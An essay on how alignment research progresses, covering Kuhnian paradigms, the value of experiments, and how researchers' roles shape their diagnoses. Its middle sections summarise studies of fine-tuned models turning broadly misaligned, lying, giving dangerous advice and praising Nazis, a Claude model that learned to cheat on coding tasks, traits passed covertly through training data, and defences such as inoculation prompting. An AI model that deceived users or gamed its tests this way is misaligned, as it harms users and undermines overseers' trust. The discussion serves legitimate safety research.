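The researcher Thomas Kwa thinks his colleagues have misread Kuhn. Wentworth has advised people in a preparadigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their way of thinking, so that ideas spread and eventually create a paradigm. Kwa replies that researchers create a paradigm by producing impressive results. He thinks they should find out which problems their rivals consider important, then solve those problems with their own methods. He suggests looking for problems that matter to people as different as Soares, Christiano and the interpretability researcher David Bau.

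In Kuhn's account, paradigms gain acceptance because they do better than their competitors on a few problems that practitioners already see as acute. Alignment researchers can therefore work towards such a result now instead of waiting for a founding idea. A method that reliably showed what a model was planning when it recognised that it was being tested might qualify, because theorists and experimenters both worry about that case.

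Kwa's strategy depends on the rivals having such a problem in common. Kuhn warned that schools with different standards talk past each other, partly because they disagree about which problems are more important to solve. Many scientists initially rejected Newton's physics because it lacked a mechanical explanation of gravity, which they considered essential. Newton's followers never supplied one, but they eventually persuaded the field to stop asking for it. An alignment result could also win acceptance by changing the standard, and it would then be hard to tell whether researchers had solved the original problem or replaced it with one they could solve.

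Shimi doubts that alignment should seek a single paradigm. Researchers could try to reach one by studying a basic concept, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. This could take decades and might produce excellent science with little practical use. Alternatively, they could settle now on what kind of AI they expect and what "well-behaved" means, then work only on that version of the problem. This would give them well-defined puzzles, but quite possibly the wrong ones.

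Shimi would have some researchers study what future AI systems will be like, others study what good behaviour means, and others try to solve the problem under the best current answers. Several paradigms could exist side by side. A commenter replied that this framework was itself an attempt to make alignment more paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. Others doubted that anyone was pushing for a single paradigm. But his warning about choosing one too early is sound. Kuhn noted that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that cannot be framed as puzzles with its tools. Alignment researchers could then make fast progress on measurable failures while giving little attention to the dangerous ones.

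### Discovery and construction

Kuhn's theory may also be the wrong way to understand alignment research. Routledge's guide to his book notes that he wrote about natural sciences such as physics and chemistry and did not see the same pattern in the social sciences or humanities. One critic of the term "preparadigmatic" objects that alignment researchers want to build something, a superintelligent AI that is good for humanity. They mostly agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it, whereas physicists without a shared paradigm may disagree about what counts as an explanation. The critic adds that Kuhn's theory has little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies.

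Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, made a similar objection to Ngo. People improved and combined many components to achieve spaceflight and to get from vacuum tubes to microscopic transistors. He thinks it would have been a mistake to ask which component solved the hard problem. If alignment is like this, thousands of people could make progress without a founding idea, and effort would be the main constraint on that progress.

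Kuhn argued that scientists can usually choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, while engineers often have to work on whatever is urgent with the tools they have. On this account, alignment researchers are in the same position as engineers, and their slow progress may come from the urgency of their problem as much as from the immaturity of their field.

But Drexler's examples are less reassuring than they look. Engineers can work without a single theory much more easily than without a way to test what they build. Rocket engineers could take Newton's mechanics for granted, and they could see when a rocket exploded. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained network will do in new situations, and a deceptive system might pass its tests. They may also agree that an AI should be good for humanity without agreeing on what evidence would show that a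 particular system is.

### Puzzles inside a larger problem

An agenda can have a paradigm in one sense but not in another. In his postscript, Kuhn accepted that even the schools of an immature field share paradigms of some kind. In a mature field, he argued, the paradigm also identifies good puzzles and all but guarantees that a skilled researcher can solve them. He thought that a scientific community typically has about a hundred members, so the researchers working on a single alignment agenda could form one.

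The theory of debate is a reasonable candidate for a shared paradigm. Its researchers share an exemplar, the original complexity proof, and rules, such as that a new protocol should satisfy some version of soundness and completeness. Both later protocols came from relaxing an unrealistic assumption. Another good complexity theorist could pick an assumption to relax and start work, and colleagues would broadly agree on whether the resulting proof was correct.

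Researchers outside that group do not share this agreement. Nobody can guarantee that debate, or any other method, will achieve the larger goal of scalable oversight. Researchers also disagree about whether a theorem or a successful training run would be better evidence of progress. Interpretability researchers were in much the same position with sparse autoencoders. They had plenty of puzzles to solve but did not agree that solving them would explain a model.

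A debate theorist who asks for more colleagues and a critic who says the agenda lacks an idea may therefore both be right, since more colleagues could help prove the next theorem even if the larger goal requires a new idea. A funder choosing between them should ask how much closer the next few theorems would bring researchers to an honest superhuman system. Proofs about idealised debaters can't show this, and researchers disagree about how much experiments on current models can.

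## Whether experiments on current models produce new insight

Many experimenters think that experiments can supply ideas as well as test them. They argue that researchers are bad at predicting what trained models will do, so running more experiments will reveal things that nobody would have thought of by reasoning alone. If they are right, more compute and researcher time can produce new ideas, and an agenda that seems limited by a lack of ideas may be partly limited by a lack of those resources.

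Researchers can use a surprising result only after someone has explained it and built a method on the explanation. An agenda could have many surprising results that nobody can explain, or a good explanation with no obvious use.

### How much an experiment can tell

Information theory offers a way to make expectations precise. If a researcher thinks that a yes-or-no experiment will succeed with probability $p$, the information she expects from it, in bits, is

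$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An experiment that a researcher thinks is 50 percent likely to succeed gives her 1 bit of information. One she thinks is 5 percent likely to succeed gives her about 0.29 bits on average, because a success would give her 4.3 bits but a failure, which is much more likely, would give her only 0.07.

Two researchers can therefore agree about an experiment's design and cost but value it differently. If an experimenter gives it a 50 percent chance of success and a theorist gives it 5 percent, the experimenter expects to learn roughly 3.5 times as much from it as the theorist does. The theorist may think the experiment is a waste of money, even though a success would teach her more than it would teach the experimenter.

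A result matters only if it changes what someone does next. A coin toss carries 1 bit of information, but nobody learns anything useful from it. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and will produce something worth $500,000 if a certain effect is real, but nothing if it isn't. A pilot experiment would settle whether the effect is real. Someone who gives the effect a 50 percent chance would fund the project without a pilot, for an expected net gain of $150,000. With a pilot, she would pay for the project only if the effect were real, which raises her expected gain to $200,000, so the pilot is worth $50,000 to her. Someone who gives the effect a 5 percent chance would not fund the project without a pilot. The pilot is worth $20,000 to him, because it gives him a 5 percent chance of a $400,000 net gain.

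The pilot is worth the most, $80,000, to someone who sees a 20 percent chance that the effect exists and is therefore undecided about the project, even though it gives that person only 0.72 bits of information. It is worth nothing to someone who would keep the same plan whatever the result.

These calculations assume that researchers can list the possible results in advance, but the argument for experiments relies heavily on results that nobody would have listed.

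### How well researchers predict results

One such result came from a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to praise Nazis. Owain Evans, who worked on the study and directs the non-profit Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team had done "a little survey" to see whether people could predict this, and that the people surveyed did not expect it. Evans gave no sample size or forecasts, so the survey is only weak evidence of how badly people predict such results. He also knew of no theory that had predicted this one.

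Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to judge which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Across 45 pairs, the majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Using only the best-scoring researcher on each topic raised this to 60 percent, but that figure is inflated because Wen, Si and colleagues picked the best researchers using the same 45 pairs.

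A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and combined with a tool for finding relevant papers was right on 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs and 77 percent of the full test set of 1,585. Without this training, the leading models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 pairs to train much smaller models on a similar task.

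The result for human experts is limited evidence. They were right on 22 of 45 pairs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 63 percent for their accuracy. Only one of the five topics was alignment. The experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each prediction and were judging other people's ideas, so a researcher who has worked on a method for months may predict its results better.

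Experiments would still teach researchers a lot even if the results could be predicted fairly well. If a forecaster correctly picks the better of two methods 77 percent of the time, and is equally confident about every pair, each result still provides about 0.78 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Better forecasts would help researchers decide which experiments to run first, but would not replace many of them. However, knowing which method won gives researchers little insight unless someone works out why.

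### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues' result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset in which users asked for help with code and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the model then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

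Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the discovery was accidental. But Betley and colleagues then designed comparisons to find the cause. Evans says the misalignment disappeared when the code was secure, and mostly disappeared when users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The cause therefore seemed to be deceiving unsuspecting users rather than the insecure code itself.

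Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to look for an explanation inside the model. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning and tested how each affected behaviour. The most influential seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. On their account, fine-tuning brings out a bad character that the model had already learned from its training text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents that included stories about villains.

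Li and colleagues reject this explanation. They measured how close the original model's activations on each of 822 prompts were to its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer of each model, though many layers showed the same pattern. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

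These explanations may be compatible, since fine-tuning could change the model's persona while distance determines which prompts reveal the change. But the persona explanation is worryingly flexible. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, reports misalignment in 5.9 percent of coherent answers after fine-tuning on harmless aesthetic preferences, compared with 4 percent in an earlier study that used misaligned code. Evans suggests that recommending terrible films may be the worst thing a bad persona can do when someone asks about films. This is plausible, but it is hard to think of a dataset that this kind of explanation couldn't fit.

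Researchers found a use for these results within the year. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, then used the models without the instruction. For example, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. Telling a model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated emergent misalignment on the usual tests. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. This would also explain why the requests for a security class made such a difference.

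A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) independently presented the same method and cited a third group that applied it to reinforcement learning around the same time. This suggests the idea was easy to think of once the experimental results were known. Dubiński and colleagues say Anthropic has since used the method in training its production models, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls it the leading defence against emergent misalignment.

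However, the defence is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. Diluting the bad data with ordinary conversations had a similar weakness. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3 percent of the time when told to format its answers like the code. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore alignment, but Dubiński and colleagues found that code-related prompts could still bring out the misalignment after 10,000.

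Later work partly explains this weakness but has not removed it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts revive the bad behaviour more strongly when they produce activations closer to those in the inoculated training context, which fits Li and colleagues' account. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one comparison, this change cut misalignment outside the training domain from 41 to 17 percent, about as low as ordinary inoculation prompting achieved.

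The persona explanation also helped Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) build a forecasting method. In *Alignment Forecasting*, they try to predict, before anyone trains on a dataset, whether it will cause a failure such as deception. An AI auditor reads the data and scores how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind, because earlier work had linked emergent misalignment to a broad persona. A simple statistical model then combines this score with three other signals. On a test set in which half the cases turned out badly, the method was right 69.7 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right close to 50 percent of the time when asked directly. Removing the examples the method flagged from real training data usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but made little difference in an audit of open-ended behaviour.

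### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In the version that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

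Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount $\varepsilon u$. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $\varepsilon J u$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own parameters change by

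$$\Delta\theta = \eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\varepsilon\lVert Ju\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The dot product is positive if the student moves in the same direction as the teacher. It can't be negative, so to a first approximation, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction, whether the inputs are about cats or numbers. The argument holds only if the two models share a starting point, because the outputs of unrelated models also differ for other reasons. This fits the experiments, since Evans says transmission was much stronger between models with a common ancestor.

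The mathematics is elementary, and someone could have done it years earlier, but the experiment gave people a reason to care about the answer. The theorem leaves a lot unexplained. It gives the direction of one small step but doesn't predict how much a student will like cats after thousands of steps. It applies to a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas the teacher in the number experiment has only received an instruction.

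Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. Transmission was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 percent without one. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

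Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and of the context used in training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the student can move toward the teacher by too little to affect its behaviour. But their evidence comes from small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's own service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

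Researchers still do not agree on how the trait gets into the numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes several candidate explanations. One is that the signal lies in the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers, and Nief and colleagues cite a study that eliminated the effect by ignoring those places in training. Researchers even dispute whether the effect requires a particular kind of training algorithm. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can also sometimes pass between unrelated models if the training questions cover a wide enough range of subjects, a case the theorem does not cover. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one of several forms of "covert influence", in which people and language models can detect little or no trace of the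 trait in the data.

Work on subliminal learning has so far been less productive than work on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation prompting also works against subliminal learning. Developers can also use the result without understanding why it happens. They can track which model produced their training data and avoid data from a related model that might be misaligned, even if a filter finds nothing wrong. That precaution would not be enough if traits can also pass between unrelated models.

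### Do the findings depend on current models?

A sceptic could say that these experiments mostly reveal quirks of today's models and training methods. Nief and colleagues' results are good evidence of this for subliminal learning. If an effect depends on the size of a LoRA addition, we may learn little from it about a future system that developers train differently.

Emergent misalignment has held up better. Evans says training on insecure code affected weaker models much less, perhaps because they didn't understand what made the behaviour deceptive, so more capable models may be more vulnerable. He also describes an Anthropic study in which a Claude model, trained with something close to the company's normal process, learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. Chen, Lee and colleagues developed their forecasts on 12 weaker models and tested them on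 five stronger ones, which is some evidence that the patterns extend to more capable systems. But the stronger group included GPT-4.1, which is far behind the best models of 2026.

Researchers can repeat an experiment on each new generation of models to see whether the result still holds. Repeating it makes the findings more useful but takes more work, and it cannot show what will happen in a system that nobody has built.

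### Surprises without a method

Some experiments produce surprising results that have no obvious use in training better models. Evans describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, all of them true of Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views. Another model, trained to give birds their nineteenth-century names, sometimes answered as if it were living in that century.

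But a result can be valuable because it rules out an approach. A developer who planned to make training data safe by checking each example for harmful content should change that plan after the Hitler experiment, because every example would pass. Conditional misalignment similarly gives developers a reason to test models in contexts that resemble their training data. Both results have value, by the standard of the pilot experiment, for anyone who would otherwise have relied on the simpler check.

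It is harder to say how often experiments produce anything this useful. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are famous because they were surprising, and they don't show how many other experiments found nothing interesting. Anyone who judged the rate by these two cases would almost certainly overestimate it.

### Does theory have to come first?

Theorists can reply that an experiment is informative only if someone knows what to look for. For example, the original theory of debate gave researchers a game to test, and human debaters later exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Someone with no interest in how training generalises might also see a result like emergent misalignment as a bug.

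The discovery of emergent misalignment shows that researchers can find something important without a theory, but they needed hypotheses to make sense of it. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but this didn't happen when the users in the training data said they wanted the code for a security class. The comparison was useful because it separated the effect of bad intent from the effect of bad code. Theory probably helps less with finding surprising results than with choosing which experiment to run after one.

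How much researchers gain from a theory to guide their experiments depends on what the experiments cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 100 experiments produces a useful surprise, and that a good theory would raise this to 1 in 10. If an experiment costs $100, the theory reduces the expected cost of a useful surprise from $10,000 to $1,000, and researchers could easily manage without it. If each experiment requires a $1 million training run, the theory saves $90 million per useful surprise. Automated researchers could make it cheaper to explore small models without much theory, but they would not remove the compute cost of training large ones.

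## How training, role and incentives shape a researcher's diagnosis

A theorist may give an experiment a 5 percent chance of success while an experimenter who has read the same papers gives it 50 percent. Their jobs could partly explain the difference. One possible reason is comparative advantage, meaning that researchers report where their own next hour of work would help most, which depends on their skills. Another is selection, because people tend to join the approach they already believe in. A third is motivated judgement, in which an answer becomes easier to believe because a researcher's career, employer or funder rewards it.

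Comparative advantage and motivated judgement are easy to confuse because either would lead theorists to say that a lack of ideas limits progress and experimenters to say that a lack of experiments does. But motivated judgement is a bias in how people weigh evidence, whereas comparative advantage can produce this disagreement without anyone making a mistake.

### Two honest answers

Suppose that a theorist and an experimenter work on the same agenda and agree on every fact about it. One more usable idea is worth 10 points of progress, and one more experiment is worth 1. In a month, the theorist can produce half a usable idea on average or run one experiment. The experimenter can produce a twentieth of an idea or run eight experiments. (All these numbers are invented.)

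If $v_k$ is the value of one unit of output $k$, and $a_{jk}$ is how much of it researcher $j$ produces in a month, then that researcher's marginal product is

$$m_{jk} = v_k \, a_{jk}$$

The theorist adds 5 points a month by looking for ideas and 1 by running experiments. The experimenter adds half a point by looking for ideas and 8 by running experiments. If someone asks them what the agenda needs, and each takes this to mean "what should I do next?", the theorist will correctly say ideas and the experimenter will correctly say experiments.

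Comparative advantage depends on what each person gives up. The theorist gives up two experiments for each idea, and the experimenter gives up 160. An idea is worth ten experiments, so the theorist should look for ideas and the experimenter should run experiments, even though both agree on what an idea is worth.

A funder also has to consider cost. If a month of the theorist's time costs \$20,000 and a month of the experimenter's costs \$40,000 including compute, then \$1,000 buys 0.25 points of progress from the theorist and 0.2 from the experimenter. So the funder should hire another theorist, and the experimenter should agree, even though he is right to keep running experiments himself.

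| Question | Theorist's answer | Experimenter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is an idea worth more than an experiment? | Yes | Yes |
| What should I do next month? | Look for ideas | Run experiments |
| Whom should a funder hire next? | A theorist | A theorist |

The binding constraint is the answer to the last question. If cheaper compute cut the experimenter's monthly cost to \$25,000, his work would yield 0.32 points per \$1,000 and effort would become the binding constraint. But neither researcher would have a reason to change their daily work.

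If a theorist and an experimenter disagree only because they have different comparative advantages, the disagreement should disappear when they are asked a more precise question, such as what a stranger with a million dollars should buy. If they still disagree, they must differ about the facts or about what counts as success.

The example assumes a tenfold difference in producing ideas and an eightfold difference in running experiments. Differences this large may be common. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) surveyed professors at roughly 150 American institutions about how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and \$68 to avoid an hour of administration. Researchers who would pay more for an input presumably expect to do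 more with it, so the paper used their answers to infer how productive they believed themselves to be. By this measure, researchers at the 90th percentile were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th within a major field, and about 29 times as productive within narrower fields.

Bertolotti and colleagues treat these figures as plausible upper bounds, partly because the choices were hypothetical. The figures also describe general productivity rather than skill at theory or experiments. But in the model, some researchers can depend more on money and others more on time, and two such people could easily disagree about what their field lacks.

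### Joining and staying

Selection can produce a consensus within a research group before its members have learned anything from working there. Suppose that half of all newcomers to alignment think an agenda lacks ideas, and that they are four times as likely as the others to join a group of theorists. Then 80 percent of the group's recruits will arrive already thinking that the agenda lacks ideas. A few years of practice will give them a comparative advantage in theory and another reason to say that the agenda needs it.

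Researchers could undo this sorting by switching topics when the evidence changed, but switching can be difficult. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for particular topics, such as pediatric brain tumors. He compared each topic with scientists' earlier publications, looked at who applied, and found that similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

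Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly \$4 million in funding to change research direction by 30 percent, a common amount in his data. Each competition offered only about \$2–3 million. He also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the funded topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

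An alignment theorist with a laptop can probably change direction more easily than the head of a biomedical laboratory. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after years of work on them, without needing a large financial incentive to do so. But alignment researchers who want academic careers may face some of the same pressures as other scientists. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* links a one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation to about 26 percent more citation impact, with smaller rewards for more experienced researchers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who try to change discipline are at a disadvantage when they apply for a PhD. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. Those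 who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact.

Sticking with a topic can also make it harder to see when to leave it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but after 2013 their work had less impact, and the gap widened gradually over a decade. Such a researcher would have kept publishing and seen little sign of trouble in any one year. The study shows an association, so persistence may not have caused the loss of impact. Still, a theorist who keeps finding counterexamples or an experimenter who keeps finding publishable effects could mistake steady output for progress on the agenda.

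### Expertise and bias in grant review

Motivated judgement is difficult to demonstrate because reviewers who favour their own field may know more about its merits. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found a way to separate bias from expertise in NIH grant review. Biased reviewers would favour all applications in their own area, good or bad, while better-informed reviewers would favour the good ones and reject more of the bad ones.

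In her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would have confused relatedness with quality. But committees have permanent and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but different amounts of influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. She measured the quality of both funded and rejected applications by counting citations to papers the applicants published soon afterwards on the same work.

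In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation's improvement in quality. So reviewers were biased in favour of their own area, but they were also better at identifying strong applications there, which slightly outweighed the bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent.

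In an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), researchers gave lower scores to grant proposals that were closer to their own expertise. The experiment took place inside a real grant competition at an American medical school, where 142 researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or about one another, and applicants did not know who was evaluating them. The evaluators closest to a proposal's topic scored it about 1 point lower on a 10-point scale than those farthest from it. If only the closest experts had scored each proposal, its rank would have changed by about 32 places on average.

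Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, which would explain this pattern. Self-interest does not explain it well. Evaluators who wanted to hold back competitors should have been especially harsh on the proposals closest to their own work, but scores changed smoothly with distance. Seniority also made no detectable difference.

The two studies are compatible. Li's reviewers knew whose work they were judging, had cited some of it, and argued for it in a committee. Boudreau and colleagues removed those influences, leaving only the reviewers' knowledge of the subject. An expert may therefore judge an anonymous idea in her own field severely but still support the field, and the colleagues she respects, when a committee divides up money.

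Expertise in an alignment agenda could push a researcher's diagnosis either way. A specialist in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) may want more money for ELK but also see a counterexample to every new proposal, which would make the agenda look short of ideas. An outsider who cannot see the flaws in the same proposals might be more impressed by them.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that the most novel proposals got lower scores, although they can't rule out that those proposals were worse on average. If evaluators do undervalue unfamiliar ideas, an agenda could seem to lack ideas because its experts have turned down the ones it needs. That would be hard to detect in alignment, where later citations don't measure whether a method would control a superhuman system.

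### Surveys of AI safety researchers

There is much less direct evidence about AI safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about risk rather than research agendas. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Safety researchers were more likely to hold the second view.

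Field asked respondents to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI. Safety researchers gave it an average of 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Someone who expects today's methods to lead to AGI has more reason to think that experiments on today's models are informative, so this difference could lead to different diagnoses.

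But the sample supports only weak conclusions. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average answer to each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered this part of the survey.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 58 percent had never heard of scalable oversight or had only heard of it. Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the survey can't show whether learning about it made experts more concerned or whether they learned about it because they were concerned.

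In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about studies that collect data directly from people. Most respondents thought such studies were valuable. But technical researchers, about a third of the sample, tended to value them less than those in governance or the social sciences did, and worked with other disciplines less often.

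Technical researchers who undervalue experiments with human judges and debaters may look for the debate agenda's missing ingredient in theory or compute instead. A machine learning researcher who undervalues these experiments may be bad at running human studies, may have entered the field because she preferred working with models, or may have a mentor who doesn't count such studies as real research. Bo and colleagues mainly blame unfamiliarity and incompatible ideas about evidence, but some people in their study also reported tensions with mentors and institutions. The biggest practical barriers were shortages of time, funding and study participants, so the diagnosis here is effort-limited.

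Bo and colleagues have a professional stake too, since they have expertise in research with human subjects, as they acknowledge. They also note that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably already interested in such research.

A survey's average answer depends on who takes part. *Expert Survey* (2025) covered research priorities in AI reliability and security. About half its respondents held academic positions, and over a quarter worked in industry research. With those proportions reversed, the ranking might have been different even if no researcher's views had changed.

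Training programmes provide another kind of evidence. In the MATS Research interviews, most organisations wanted people to run experiments. That finding is useful to job seekers, but a hiring manager is in the same position as the experimenter in the worked example, because an organisation with a backlog of experiments needs people to run them whether or not the field would gain more from a new theory. Groups that hire many people also have more vacancies than a theorist who works alone, so a list of vacancies probably understates the demand for new ideas.

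### Employers and funders

Showing that employees adopt a diagnosis because it suits their employer is much harder than identifying which diagnoses would suit each kind of employer.

A company that builds advanced AI benefits if alignment is effort-limited, because it can then hire more people, buy more processors and run more AI agents while it continues to develop its models. If an agenda needed twenty years of conceptual work, the company would have a strong reason to stop developing them. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that human researchers were the bottleneck when describing AI agents that run on the kind of model their employer sells. They may well be right, and people inside such companies have better access to the largest models. Like Li's reviewers, these insiders could be both better informed and more biased than outsiders.

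One critic who has argued with Anthropic employees for years suspects that they have biased reasons for thinking alignment is fairly easy, but he has found it harder than he expected to make a decisive case against their view. Another person in the same discussion guessed that Anthropic's leaders thought the risk from misalignment was about a fifth as large as he did, while opinionated staff on its alignment science team were closer to his own view. If he is right, working for the same company hasn't led them to agree about the risk.

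Non-profit groups need donors and a reason to exist, which can influence their diagnosis even though they have no models to sell. It would be awkward for a group founded to work on theory to conclude that theory is no longer needed, or for one that campaigns for slower AI development to conclude that routine experiments are enough. Small groups may also depend on one or two funders, whose opinions then strongly influence the group even if nobody mentions them.

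University researchers need publications, and their students need to finish within a few years. This favours problems with clear benchmarks over problems that might take a decade to formulate. Academics also tend to have less compute than companies, so they may see a shortage of processors where a company sees a shortage of people. Tenure lets some academics spend years on an unfashionable idea, but they usually have to publish first to earn it.

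A government institute doesn't have to sell a product or publish in prestigious journals. But ministers want answers about models about to be released, which favours testing over slow theoretical work. The institute may also rely on companies for early access to those models, which would give it a reason not to antagonise those companies.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't refute it. A theorist may think ELK lacks ideas because she trained as a theorist, works with theorists and depends on a donor who likes theory, but she may still be right. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The same kind of explanation also applies equally to her critics, whose views may reflect their own training, colleagues and funding.

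When other people can check a researcher's argument, her training, role and incentives are irrelevant to whether they should accept it. For example, whether ARC's counterexample to a training strategy is possible doesn't depend on who thought of it. But many diagnoses rest on a researcher's overall impression of an agenda, which outsiders can't check. They have to decide how far to trust her judgement, so they need to know how likely she would have been to give the same diagnosis if it were false.

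Let $I$ be the claim that an agenda is idea-limited and $S$ the event that a researcher says so. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid S)}{P(\text{not } I \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid I)}{P(S \mid \text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}$$

Suppose a theorist has a 95 percent chance of naming ideas as the bottleneck if they are, and an 80 percent chance if they aren't. A listener who thought it 50 percent likely that ideas were the bottleneck should move only to about 54 percent after hearing her say so. If an experimenter's chances of saying the same thing are 40 percent and 5 percent, the same listener should move from 50 percent to about 89 percent after hearing it from him.

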